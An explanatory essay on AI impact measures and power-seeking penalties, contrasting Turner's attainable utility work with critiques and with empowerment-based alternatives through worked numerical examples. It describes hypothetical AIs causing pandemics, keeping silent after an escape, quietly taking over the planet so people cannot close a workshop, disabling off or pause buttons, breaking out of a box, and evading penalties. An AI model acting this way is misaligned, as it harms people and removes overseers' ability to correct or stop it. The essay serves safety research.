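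Turner had already discussed a similar but smaller case with a reader, who imagined an AI assistant meant to keep you healthy. Its objective is maximized if you are dead, because you can't fall ill any more. Killing you wouldn't give the assistant any power, and it would probably lead other people to switch it off. Turner accepted that an agent might do this, but replied that it isn't a catastrophe in the conjecture's sense because it doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. That reply doesn't work for a pandemic that kills most of the world's population.

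### The laboratory in numbers

A made-up example shows how each equation applies to Krakovna's case. The AI has a discount factor of 0.99 and earns 1 point for each virus it designs. It can produce one design per step now, or two per step after spending one step on a textbook. Decontaminating would also take one step. The laboratory is fully automatic and would keep running after a pandemic.

Once the AI has read the textbook, it can collect 2 + 2 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.99² and so on, for a total of 200. Before reading it, the best plan is to read it at once and collect the same rewards one step later, when they are worth 198. If the AI waits a step before starting this plan, it can collect 196.02, so waiting reduces the total by 1.98. Reading raises its attainable utility from 198 to 200. Equation 5 divides this gain of 2 by 1.98, which gives a penalty of about 1.01λ.

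Now suppose the AI makes a design without decontaminating, and a virus gets out. Everyone dies, but the AI can still read the textbook and then make two designs per step. Its attainable utility is 198 whether or not it causes the pandemic, so the penalty is 0.

We can do the same for the paperclip-maker at the hub, whose attainable utility rises from 99 to 100 when it converts the world. Waiting lowers that utility by 0.99. Equation 5 divides the gain of 1 by 0.99 and again gives about 1.01λ.

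| Action | Equation 2 | Equation 3 | Equation 4 | Equation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one design | 0.005λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one design and cause a pandemic | 0.005λ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read the textbook | 0.01λ | 0.01λ | 1.01λ | 1.01λ |
| Convert the world into paperclips | 0.01λ | 0.01λ | 1.01λ | 1.01λ |
| Make one design, cause a pandemic and lose the laboratory | 0.99λ | 1.01λ | 100λ | 0 |

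All four equations treat a design that ends in a pandemic like any other design. Equation 3 leaves out the immediate reward, which removes the small penalty that both kinds of design received under equation 2. Equation 4 divides by the cost of waiting, which makes the penalties for reading and for converting the world about a hundred times larger.

In the last row, the laboratory needs people and shuts down permanently when they die. Equation 4 gives an enormous penalty for this, and equation 5 gives none. An AI that plans well wouldn't need the penalty, as Turner could argue, because it would foresee the shutdown and never give up nearly 200 points to save one step. But this protects people only while the AI needs them to run the laboratory, and it doesn't protect them if the AI fails to foresee either the escape or the shutdown.

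Raising λ doesn't make the laboratory safer. Without the textbook, the AI can collect 100 points by making one design per step forever. Reading is worth an extra 98 points, so the AI stops reading once λ exceeds about 97. It then works more slowly, but it still doesn't decontaminate, because the penalty for skipping decontamination is 0 whatever the value of λ. The paperclip-maker, by contrast, converts the world unless λ exceeds about 98, at which point the penalty outweighs the 99 points it would gain.

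This is a serious problem for Turner's proposed method of choosing λ, in which designers start with a very high value and slowly lower it until the agent does something useful. He had proved that this avoids catastrophe if every catastrophic plan receives a much larger penalty than the reasonable plans do, for example ten times as large. In the laboratory, the reasonable plan of reading a textbook receives a penalty of 1.01λ and the pandemic receives none. The AI is therefore dangerous even before the designers lower λ.

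### Why the size of the harm drops out

Reading a textbook and destroying the world receive the same penalty because the size of the gain cancels out in Equation 5. The equation divides the agent's gain from acting by its loss from waiting. When the best action earns nothing immediately, that loss is the same gain discounted by one step. The loss is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 in the laboratory and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 at the hub, so the ratio is 1/0.99 in both cases.

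In such cases, the penalty depends on how closely the agent follows the best plan for its goal and on how many steps the plan takes. Suppose the textbook has ten chapters, each taking one step, and the AI can't use any of it until it has finished. It would receive a penalty of 1.01λ for each chapter, or about 9.7λ in total after discounting. This is more than nine times the penalty for turning the world into paperclips in one step. A real conversion would take many steps and so receive a larger total penalty, but only because it was slow. Similarly, the agent in the off-switch test received a penalty for following the best plan to the goal, but not for reaching it. Shah concluded from a more general analysis that equation 5 is closer to an instruction to settle for a less than optimal result than to a measure of impact or power.

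The penalty is small even if the AI has something to gain from the pandemic. Suppose it has read the textbook, but at every step there is a 1% chance that people will close the laboratory for good. It can collect 200 points if it kills everyone while making its next two designs, but can expect only 196.02 if it waits a step. Equation 5 now measures a gain from killing everyone, because that removes the people who might have stopped the AI, but the penalty is only about 0.5λ, half the penalty for reading the textbook. Making the same two designs safely carries no penalty. To deter the AI from killing everyone, λ would have to be about 198, twice the value that stopped it from reading in the earlier example.

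Chantiel had suspected something like this about the paperclip-maker. If self-copying machines began to consume the world, an agent whose penalty covered only its own goal might build a barrier around its paperclip factories and let the machines consume the rest. Chantiel wasn't sure this was realistic, but equation 5 would favour it if the barrier preserved the agent's ability to make paperclips without adding to it.

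### Turner's case for dealing with power first

Turner's defence was that he had set out to solve power-seeking first. He was thinking about superintelligent systems, and often asked what design would lead such an agent to put a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world. He thought power-seeking might be the main way sufficiently intelligent systems would affect the world. And if we can't deal with power-seeking alone, we can't deal with it and smaller side effects together.

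The last step of this argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help with the virus, because it treats the remaining harms as smaller ones that people can correct later. Nobody can correct a pandemic that has killed nearly everyone. The threat of punishment, which Turner expected to stop a smart system from breaking vases, also wouldn't help much if the leak killed people before they traced it to the laboratory.

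Turner was also reluctant to go back to random goals because he thought a superintelligent agent could build a "delusion box" to keep its ability to achieve those goals constant while gaining enormous power. If so, designers had to choose between a penalty that ignores the virus and one that an extremely capable agent could evade. Still, he agreed that Shah and others had given good arguments against his particular equations, and he defended only the underlying idea of an agent that pursues its goal without becoming more able to pursue it. Shah doubted that even this idea made sense.

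When Turner finished the series of essays in 2020, he published his confidence in several of its claims:

- He gave 70% to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, with a note that Krakovna's intuitions pointed the other way.
- He gave 65% to the claim that, for superhuman agents, it is better to penalize gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal than gains in its ability to achieve others.
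- He gave only 25% to the existence of any simple formula that would prevent catastrophes.

He had changed his mind about own-goal penalties by the time Chantiel wrote to him, and later in 2021 he told Filan that he was less excited about impact measures for very advanced AI. One reason was that they don't address whether training gives a system the goal its designers wrote down.

Krakovna suggested testing penalties on power-seeking by giving an agent three options: put a strawberry on a plate, put it there while taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should make the agent choose the first. She suspected that a penalty on the agent's own goal would make it switch between the other two, depending on λ. The paperclip-maker behaves this way, converting the world when λ is below about 98 and doing nothing when λ is higher. The laboratory AI has a middle option, designing viruses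 without reading the textbook, but people die in that case too.

A design can give priority to power and still account for other harms. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five separate goals, in strict order of importance: defer to people, preserve their access to the off-switch, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do its task. The low-impact goal uses a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs. Because low impact comes before the task, no number of virus designs could make up for a virus's escape, but only if the measure registers the escape as an impact.

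### What a two-sided penalty on random goals would register

A two-sided penalty on random goals would often register the escape, provided that the goals are about the world as a whole. Suppose the laboratory AI could eventually bring about any of nine lasting situations, and people are alive in eight of them. We give each situation a random reward between 0 and 1. Before the escape, an AI that cares about the distant future can expect 0.9 per step, the average maximum of nine such rewards. After the escape, only the situation without people is left, and the AI can expect only 0.5. Its ability to earn reward has fallen by 44%, so the penalty is 0.44λ.

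Reading the textbook changes the AI's ability to achieve any of these goals by at most about 1%, because the AI could always read it one step later. The penalty for the pandemic is therefore more than forty times the penalty for reading. Unlike equation 5, this measure depends on the size of the change. Chantiel, too, expected a penalty that uses many goals to deal with the self-copying machines.

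The penalty works here only because it counts losses as well as gains in the AI's ability to achieve random goals. A penalty on gains alone would register nothing, because the virus's escape leaves the AI less able to achieve most of those goals. But according to *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a two-sided penalty can also hinder desirable changes, such as a laboratory wiping out malaria.

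The penalty would miss the pandemic altogether if, for example, the random goals rewarded only the contents of the laboratory's freezers and databases, because the AI could achieve those goals equally well with everyone outside dead. This could easily happen by accident. The single random goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* was based on what the agent observed, and an AI that sees only through the laboratory's cameras might never observe the town next door. The penalty would also miss the deaths of people whose lives the AI could never have affected, because those deaths wouldn't reduce its ability to achieve any goal.

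A small risk of escape is harder to deter than a certain escape. Suppose each design made without decontamination has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting the pandemic. The expected loss of ability is then about 0.044%, and the penalty is 0.00044λ. A careless AI makes one design per step, while a careful one makes half as many because it spends every other step decontaminating. For the careful AI to score higher, λ would have to be above about 1,100. At that value, any harmless action that changed the AI's abilities by 1% would bring a penalty equal to the reward for 11 designs, which would rule out much useful work. And if the AI doesn't know that viruses can escape, it expects no loss of ability, so no value of λ will make it careful.

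The worst failure comes after the virus has escaped. Filan gave Turner an example from Krakovna's *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. An agent leaving a house opens the door, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes it. Under a stepwise baseline, once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase. Closing the door therefore counts as a change, which gives the agent a reason to leave it open.

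The laboratory AI would have the same reason not to warn people. Suppose this is the last step at which a warning would stop the pandemic. If the AI does nothing, its average ability to achieve the random goals falls to 0.5. If it warns people, the ability stays at 0.9. This is 80% higher than if it did nothing, so under the two-sided penalty the AI receives a penalty of 0.8λ for stopping the pandemic, nearly twice the penalty for starting it. A penalty on losses alone would neither discourage nor encourage the warning.

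Turner told Filan that he had liked the stepwise baseline because it allows the world to respond to the agent. If people dislike what an agent has done and try to correct it, their response becomes part of the new baseline, so the agent has a reason not to interfere. But the formula treats people correcting an agent the same way as wind blowing through a door, and Turner didn't know how to get the benefit without the problem. Filan suggested that an agent might respect the effects of human choices while still offsetting the effects of the wind. The spread of a virus seems more like an effect of the wind, but it depends on people choosing to go to work and visit their relatives, so even this distinction would be hard to apply to a pandemic.

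## A vase broken on the other side of the planet

A penalty on random goals applies to a pandemic only if the pandemic changes what the AI itself can do. Turner acknowledged this limit in an online exchange with Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher. He asked Holtman to imagine an agent with an AUP penalty breaking a vase on the other side of the planet. The agent was never going to use or move that vase, so losing it would not change the agent's attainable utility.

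### Pigeons and cats

Holtman had asked whether an impact measure could work without any information about what people value. In his example, a mobile AI has to drive over one person, some number of pigeons or some number of cats. People have definite views about how these compare. Holtman doubted that designers could reproduce those views by adjusting the constants in a formula that counts lost options. The AI has about as many options left after killing ten cats as it does after killing two pigeons.

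Turner answered that he sees two purposes for impact measures. One is to stop very capable AI systems from seeking power in catastrophic ways. The other is to penalize unwanted side effects, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. He expected that a clean solution to power-seeking, if one exists, would need no information about values.

He also thought designers could make a lot of progress on side effects without that information, and cited the SafeLife results. But he agreed that a full solution would need it. Some effects matter only because of what people value, like the difference between cats and pigeons. Others happen too far from the agent to reduce its options. These are separate problems, because designers who knew exactly how much every vase was worth would still need a formula that covered vases outside the agent's reach.

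In the same discussion, Krakovna suggested that an agent might learn much of this information by observing how people have arranged the world. Designers could then give more weight to situations in which the cats are alive. Holtman replied that the information is still there, only less visible. If an agent learns from a button that its owner presses when displeased, each press is a single bit, but the owner uses everything they know about cats and pigeons to decide when to press it.

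### Whose ability counts

On AXRP, Turner defended using the robot's abilities as a proxy for the owner's by saying the robot's abilities set a lower bound on what the owner can do. If the robot can still fetch the vase, and the owner can still tell it to, the owner can still have the vase.

Turner added that the robot's ability doesn't always reflect the owner's. A robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner, which doesn't help the owner. But measuring people's abilities directly would require a list of the actions a person can take, and he said he didn't know how to deal with the problems this raises.

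The lower bound also protects only people who can give the robot orders. Suppose a purchasing AI in Oslo hurries a delivery, causing a lorry in Santiago to knock over a woman's vase. The AI can still do as much for its owner as before, but the woman could never give it orders, so its abilities never guaranteed her anything.

Shah's objection to the penalty on an agent's own goal also applies, with less force, to a penalty on random goals. People are harmed when they become less able to pursue their goals, but the penalty restricts the AI's ability to pursue other goals, so we need a reason to expect it to protect people. An agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. However, this depends on the agent's own body and surroundings, and the vase in Santiago affects neither.

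Shah suggested filling the gap with the premise that as long as an AI has little power, everyone else can pursue their goals about as well as if the AI didn't exist. If so, a penalty that keeps the AI's power low would also keep people safe. Shah thought this was basically Turner's conjecture, and he didn't believe it unless the penalty was so strong that the AI did nothing.

The premise is quite plausible if "little power" means that the AI can't do much with the equipment it has, but a penalty on gaining power can't ensure that. The penalty can ensure that the AI hasn't gained any power, but if that is all "little power" means, the premise is false, as the virus laboratory shows. The premise therefore helps only if designers also limit what they give the AI at the start.

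### From a vase to a city

The hurried order could also lead a chemical plant in Santiago to skip a safety check, causing an explosion that destroys the city. If the purchasing AI's random goals concern only its own warehouse, it can achieve them as well as before, so the penalty is zero, as it was for the vase.

A large enough catastrophe might affect the warehouse indirectly by cutting off its supplies. The penalty would then depend on the shortage, not the deaths. If another supplier had the same parts in stock, the penalty could be zero again.

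Designers could instead choose random goals about the complete state of the world, including every vase, but the penalty would then also block harmless actions. Suppose for simplicity that the AI can do nothing more after placing the order, and that each random goal gives every possible state of the world an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The rewards of any two states then differ by 1/3 on average, whether the states differ by a grain of sand, a vase or a city. A penalty strong enough to protect the city would therefore also stop the AI from disturbing the sand.

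The penalty in the laboratory example grew with the harm because the pandemic ruled out situations that the AI could have brought about. The purchasing AI, however, cannot choose how life in Santiago goes. To give the city more weight than the vase, designers would have to specify which differences between worlds matter, and this is the information about values that Holtman asked about.

### Preserving the ability to do future tasks

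Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If it breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They therefore reward the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. In a world without chance events, the reward is proportional to

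average over future tasks of γ^max(n, n′)

Here γ is the discount factor and n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete the task from its present situation. n′ is the number of steps an imaginary copy of the agent would need if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The agent gets the full reward when its current task ends and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each step before then. The researchers gave this reward as much weight as they could without stopping the agent from doing its current task.

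Suppose γ is 0.99 and the copy would need ten steps to put flowers in the vase. The agent gets 0.90 for that task whether it needs ten steps or only five, because the formula uses the larger of the agent's and the copy's step counts. If the agent has broken the vase, it gets nothing. The method therefore penalizes lost ability and ignores gains, so it serves only the second of Turner's purposes.

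The comparison with the copy also removes the incentive to take a customer's sushi away. If the agent had done nothing, the customer would have eaten the sushi. The copy therefore can't do any task that requires the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by saving it.

Krakovna and colleagues had the copy do nothing from the start because of the door example, in which a stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door against the wind. In the future-tasks method, the copy is still at home with the door shut and the vase intact, so the agent loses every task that needs the vase unless it closes the door.

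The same change would improve the laboratory AI's behavior. Its copy never let a virus escape, so if the future tasks involve living people, the AI has a reason to warn everyone after an escape, whereas a stepwise baseline gave it a reason to keep quiet.

On AXRP, Filan illustrated a problem with this baseline using an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed. The patients are dead in the copy's world, so the copy can't do any task that requires them to be alive, and the agent gets no reward for keeping them alive. If the list of future tasks includes every possible state of the world, some tasks require the patients to be dead, and killing them brings the agent closer to completing those. The incentive is small, but an agent that has finished its work might have no reason not to act on it.

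The researchers tested the method in small gridworlds. Some contained the sushi, a vase or a box that can get stuck in a corner. Others were puzzles in which an agent collects coins from behind two or three boxes, and can get the coins faster by pushing the boxes into places where it can't retrieve the boxes. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

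| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, with copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | too large to compute |
| Future tasks, with copy, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to its starting state failed whenever the task required something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The exact future-tasks method made no mistakes where the researchers could compute it. The neural-network version was less reliable but was the only one that could handle three boxes.

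The method needs no information about people, because it treats every possible state of the world as an equally likely future task. A task that needs one particular grain of sand in place therefore counts as much as a task that needs a city. The neural network also learned from a stored set of 100 situations the agent had already encountered. A purchasing AI that had never encountered the vase in Santiago would have no future tasks involving it. Krakovna and colleagues suggested learning the list of tasks from human feedback, which would help with the sand and perhaps the vase.

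### Measuring what people can do

Holtman and Turner also disagreed about whether a theory of power needs to include other people. Holtman thought power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two or more parties with different goals seek power in the same world. Turner thought it should be enough to stop the AI from gaining much power for itself. Holtman answered that even if the AI doesn't need a model of everyone's power, researchers may need one to judge whether a design is safe.

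In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) gave an AI assistant a bonus for increasing a person's empowerment, or influence over their surroundings. The assistant needs to know what actions the person can take and what those actions lead to, but not what the person wants.

In one test, blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant could move them. An assistant that tried to infer the person's goal succeeded every time when it considered only two possible goals, one of them correct. When it treated every square as a possible goal, it succeeded in 50% of trials, because it sometimes put a block on the goal and left it there. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but the person needed an average of 4.8 steps instead of 2.6.

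Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an AI copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment was too slow for this, so they measured how widely the craft's final positions varied over ten random flights. People landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowering copilot and 17% with an ordinary one. But when the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, which kept many options open but never let the pilot use them.

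*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes this as perhaps the main risk of maximizing empowerment, since pursuing one goal often means giving up others. Its method assumes a single person, or treats everyone as one, and its experiments used simulated people.

An assistant that empowers one person can disempower another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a user while a bystander pursued separate goals in the same small grid. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened next, using an assistant that acted at random as the baseline. Across four sets of 100 random layouts, assistants that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The highest rate occurred when the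 assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps.

Some bystanders lost influence without any interference from the assistant. When boxes trapped a bystander in a corner, the assistant left them there because freeing them never helped the user. The woman in Santiago is in a similar position, since protecting her vase doesn't help anyone in Oslo. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user achieved less. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic when there are many.

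### A score for everyone's power

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a measure that covers a whole population. For each person, the AI lists the outcomes they might want and estimates their chance of achieving each one if they tried. It squares these chances, which favours reliable options, and adds them up to get X, the effective number of goals within the person's reach. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an X of 2. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has a 1/2 chance of achieving each outcome, so their X is 4 × 1/4, or 1.

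Leaving out an adjustment for changes over time, the population's score is

−(sum over people of 1/X)

This score does depend on the size of the harm. Suppose everyone can achieve 1,024 goals. If the woman in Santiago loses one of them along with her vase, the score falls by about a millionth. If an explosion leaves a million people with no choice about anything, it falls by almost a million. But the score works this way only if the dead stay on the list with an X of 1. If designers remove them, each death takes away a negative number and raises the score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts could become a problem in large populations.

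They chose the formula partly to protect people who have few choices left. If two people have two options each, no gain for one can make up for reducing the other to a single option. With three people, however, the score improves if one drops from two options to one and the other two rise from two to five. Heitzig and Potham (2026) give a general rule in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. If the formula raises 1/X to the power ξ (xi) and everyone starts with two options, no gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others can make up for reducing one person to a single option. Extending that protection to gains by eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33.

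The 2025 paper includes one learning experiment, with a robot, a person and a locked door in a small grid. The robot wasn't told where the person wanted to go, and it treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. The experiment is a useful demonstration of helping someone without being told their goal, but it included only one person, so it couldn't test how the robot would treat bystanders. The 2026 paper develops the theory and leaves further experiments to a companion paper.

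The AI has to predict how each person would act for every goal they might have, though it doesn't have to know what anyone wants. The prediction has to account for people's habits, mistakes, the social norms they follow and what they expect of others. This is a much larger version of the problem that led Turner to measure the robot's abilities. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model, leading to "wishful thinking". An AI that overestimated how well people could cope without a city's hospital would underestimate the harm of destroying it.

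Measuring people's power also doesn't limit the AI's own power. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It might also disable a pause button if it considered itself very useful. It might even gain more power than the people it helps, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham think it is debatable whether this is bad when people are gaining power too. Turner wanted above all to stop an AI from taking power, so he would see this as a serious drawback.

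Holtman's problem with cats and pigeons also remains. The formula gives every possible goal the same weight, so keeping a cat alive counts as much as keeping a pigeon alive. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could instead weight goals by what it learns about the ones people actually have, but it would then be using information about their values.

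## A takeover that leaves the world looking the same

An AI could also take control of the world without damaging anything in it. Turner raised this possibility while defending his idea of penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. He asked Rohin Shah to consider three plans for an agent that makes paperclips:

- make 10 paperclips a day
- make 10 a day, but take over the planet and control a conglomerate that could make millions a day and never does
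- take over the planet and make millions a day

We can call these plans the workshop, the quiet takeover and the open takeover.

### What the measures register

One way to measure impact is by physical change. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted to keep even a powerful AI from modifying the world extensively. The article *Low impact* on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considers adding up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

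Suppose a paperclip weighs a gram and the conglomerate could make five million a day. The workshop and the quiet takeover both use 10 grams of steel a day, while the open takeover uses five tonnes. Taking control of the planet also moves some atoms, but perhaps very few if the agent does it by stealing passwords and transferring shares.

To calculate POWER, suppose the agent in the workshop can only keep working or stop, while an agent that controls the planet can bring about any of nine lasting situations. We again give each situation a random reward between 0 and 1 and assume the agent cares about the distant future.

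| Plan | Steel used per day | Situations within reach | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 10 g | 2 | 0.67 |
| Quiet takeover | 10 g | 9 | 0.90 |
| Open takeover | 5 tonnes | 9 | 0.90 |

The quiet takeover is similar to the workshop in physical change, but similar to the open takeover in POWER. A penalty that applies only to lost options would also miss it, because the agent loses none.

A penalty on physical change can even give an agent a reason to take over. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of an AI asked to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI might alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if the AI had done nothing. It might also spread across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as it would otherwise have been.

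Yudkowsky made a similar objection to an early proposal of Armstrong's. In his example, an AI answers a question, the answer makes somebody sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To cancel the effect of its answer, the AI breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, imitating a hurricane as closely as it can. Another participant replied that one sneeze barely changes the probability of a hurricane, because many other chance events affect the weather, so a penalty based on the AI's probabilities wouldn't count the sneeze. This is a good reply for effects that the AI can't predict, but it doesn't cover an answer that predictably leads people to a new technology.

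### Is the quiet takeover already a catastrophe?

After a quiet takeover, people would go to work as usual, and most of them might not notice it. Many AI safety researchers would still call it a catastrophe. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes a leading worry as AI disempowering humanity "in a permanent and catastrophic fashion". The last premise of Carlsmith's argument is that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, and a quiet takeover could cause that loss while leaving the world looking the same.

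The answer is less obvious under Turner's definition, which depends on whether people can still get what they want. If the agent never uses its conglomerate, people might keep that ability, but only as long as they want nothing the agent objects to. If they decided to close the workshop, for example, the agent could stop them. They also couldn't check that the agent would leave the conglomerate idle forever.

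Turner told one reader that the harm comes from a change in who has power. He thought the continued existence of another agent that was already very powerful mattered much less if its power hadn't been catastrophic so far. So a penalty on gaining power has to work during the takeover, because afterwards there may be no further gain to penalize.

An agent with a modest goal could have a good reason to take over quietly. Suppose it wants 10 paperclips a day and no more, has a discount factor of 0.99, and faces a 1% chance each day that people will close the workshop for good. It can expect a discounted total of about 503 paperclips. If it controls the planet so that nobody can close the workshop, the total rises to 1,000, although it still makes only 10 a day.

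### Turner's instruction to a factory manager

Turner thought people already understand the difference between doing a job and becoming more able to do it. He imagined telling Shah, as the manager of a factory, to make a lot of paperclips this month, and threatening to fire him if he increased production capacity or upgraded the machines. Shah could still plan ahead and prevent problems using the capacity he started with. Turner considered this distinction a natural idea, separate from any equation meant to capture it.

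Shah didn't know what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Optimizing for paperclips means acting over time so that there are as many as possible, and becoming more able to do so means acting now so that more are possible later. Shah thought the two differed only for actions that produce paperclips immediately. A manager who orders wire on Monday for Thursday's paperclips has only become more able to make them. An agent that avoided all such preparation would have to be short-sighted, and Shah thought this would make it useless.

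Shah could make sense of the instruction to the manager only because Turner had named particular things the manager mustn't do. Even then, Shah was unsure whether the manager could repair a broken machine, buy a new factory, force the employees to work longer hours, spread propaganda that made other people give Turner paperclips, or reduce defects by using steel from a different source.

Some of these questions have an answer once we choose a baseline. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day until a machine breaks and output falls to 800. Repairing the machine adds nothing compared with the capacity at the start of the month, but it adds 200 paperclips a day compared with doing nothing. Turner's formulas use doing nothing as the baseline, so they would penalize a repair that his imaginary manager could make freely.

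It is harder to say whether longer working hours increase the factory's capacity. Going from eight hours a day to ten raises output by 25% without changing any machines, so the answer depends on whether the employees' time is part of the factory.

Shah also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. A factory manager can do the job with existing equipment, but nobody knows how to cure every cancer, so most of the work is gaining the ability. A reader asked Turner a similar question about an AI that studies materials science to invent a better solar cell. Turner answered that it depended on how much power the AI would gain by doing this compared with other plans, because the agent would avoid gaining power unnecessarily. He accepted that such agents would be uncompetitive at many tasks, though perhaps not at limited ones such as construction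 or putting apples on plates.

Turner told Shah that his questions were good. He still felt there was something to the idea, and said he would either discuss it more fully later or think about it more and explain why Shah was right. Shah thought that keeping an AI's power low would probably work, but he objected to how Turner was trying to do it.

### Gains that the agent already expects

Shah also pointed out that Turner's definition of impact can miss power gained by agents that predict the future well. Turner's essays define impact as a change in how well an agent expects to achieve its goals. In a fully predictable world, an optimal agent knows from the start what it will gain, so carrying out its plan never changes its expectations. Its attainable utility for its own goal can stay almost constant while it acquires a planet.

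Suppose the agent will take over in ten days and then make five million paperclips a day. With a discount factor of 0.99, its attainable utility will be 500 million when it takes control. Today, while the agent is still in its workshop, its attainable utility is already about 452 million, because that figure includes the paperclips it will make after the takeover. Over the ten days, the number of paperclips it can make in a day rises from 10 to five million, while its attainable utility rises by only 1% a day.

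Adding chance events doesn't solve the problem. If the takeover might fail, success raises the agent's attainable utility and failure lowers it, but Turner noted that an optimal agent doesn't expect a gain on average.

Krakovna thought the objection depended on the baseline. She imagined a bus ride on which one passenger steps on your foot and another steals your wallet. To see what the thief did to you, we should compare the ride with one on which the thief did nothing. If we likewise compare the agent's action with the agent doing nothing, a penalty can include a gain that the agent foresaw.

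This helps only if doing nothing would have greatly lowered the agent's attainable utility. One idle day delays the takeover by a day and lowers that utility by 1%, and ten idle days lower it by less than 10%. The loss from waiting is large only if people would use the time to stop the agent. Equation 5 would magnify the 1%, but it would magnify the gain from reading a textbook just as much.

A penalty on random goals is less vulnerable to Shah's objection. An agent following the best plan for making paperclips isn't following the best plan for every other goal, so its ability to achieve those goals can change, for instance when it does something irreversible. Shah preferred random goals partly for this reason, though he thought an agent under strong pressure to find loopholes could evade that penalty too. He had said on a podcast that an agent with extremely good beliefs always has the same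 power, but corrected this after Krakovna pointed out the mistake.

But an opportunity that the agent hasn't taken can also distort POWER. In the table, the agent in the workshop couldn't take over the planet. If it can, and it cares about the distant future, its POWER in the workshop is already 0.90, the same as after a takeover.

### Power within reach and power in hand

Stuart Armstrong described this as a difference between potential and actual power. A very capable AI starts with enormous potential power, because potential power includes all the power it could accumulate with its best strategy. The penalty is meant to stop the AI from turning that potential power into actual power.

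Turner discussed the difference in a talk in June 2020 under his online name, TurnTrout. Rob Miles, an audience member, asked whether an AI that is in a box but has thought of a good plan for getting out wouldn't already have the power it would have outside. Turner called this "the big issue" with defining power by what the best policy could achieve.

In Turner's own example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot a person. He thought that some strange series of movements would probably incapacitate the soldiers just because they were looking. The person is therefore still very powerful if power is measured by what the best policy could achieve, even though nobody knows which movements would work, just as nobody knows how to pick the winning lottery ticket.

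His preferred solution was to measure power by how well a learning algorithm of roughly human ability would achieve many different goals in the same situation. The algorithm wouldn't discover the movements, so by this measure the person facing the soldiers has little power.

This test separates the workshop from the quiet takeover. A stand-in of human ability could make about 10 paperclips a day if it ran the workshop, but could order five million by email if it ran the conglomerate. The result is the same no matter how long ago the agent foresaw the takeover.

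The test is hard to make exact. Ben Pace, another audience member, asked how to tell which plans such an algorithm could find. Turner suggested limiting its information or the time it spends searching, but had no clean answer. The test could also underrate an agent that controls the planet through machinery too complicated for the stand-in to operate.

Shah objected that if "power" means whatever people would intuitively recognise as power, designers might as well tell an AI to be nice or to do what they mean. Turner replied that the question was still useful because we can formalise many of our intuitions about power. But he later said that Shah's argument made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formal version of "don't gain power". In a sense, the agent always had the power, and the only change is that we realise it. Turner suspected that people use a perhaps clumsy rule of thumb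 when they judge that someone else is gaining power.

Armstrong also showed that an AUP penalty can stay small while an agent's power grows, if the agent can restrict its own future actions. The penalty depends on what the agent itself could do next, which can differ from its control over the world. To Armstrong's surprise, the part of the penalty that covers losses of power still worked, but that part doesn't address a quiet takeover, which is a gain in power. Turner thought it slightly more likely than not that the problem had no clean solution, though he said he hadn't thought about it very hard. Armstrong hoped that AUP could work for superintelligent systems but expected that it wouldn't.

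### Separate terms for control and impact

Designers could give an agent separate goals for preserving human control and limiting its impact, so that keeping its impact low can't make up for a loss of control. Nayebi does this in a design for *corrigible* agents, which let people correct them or switch them off. The design has five ranked goals. He first posted it in July 2025 and presented it at a workshop in January 2026.

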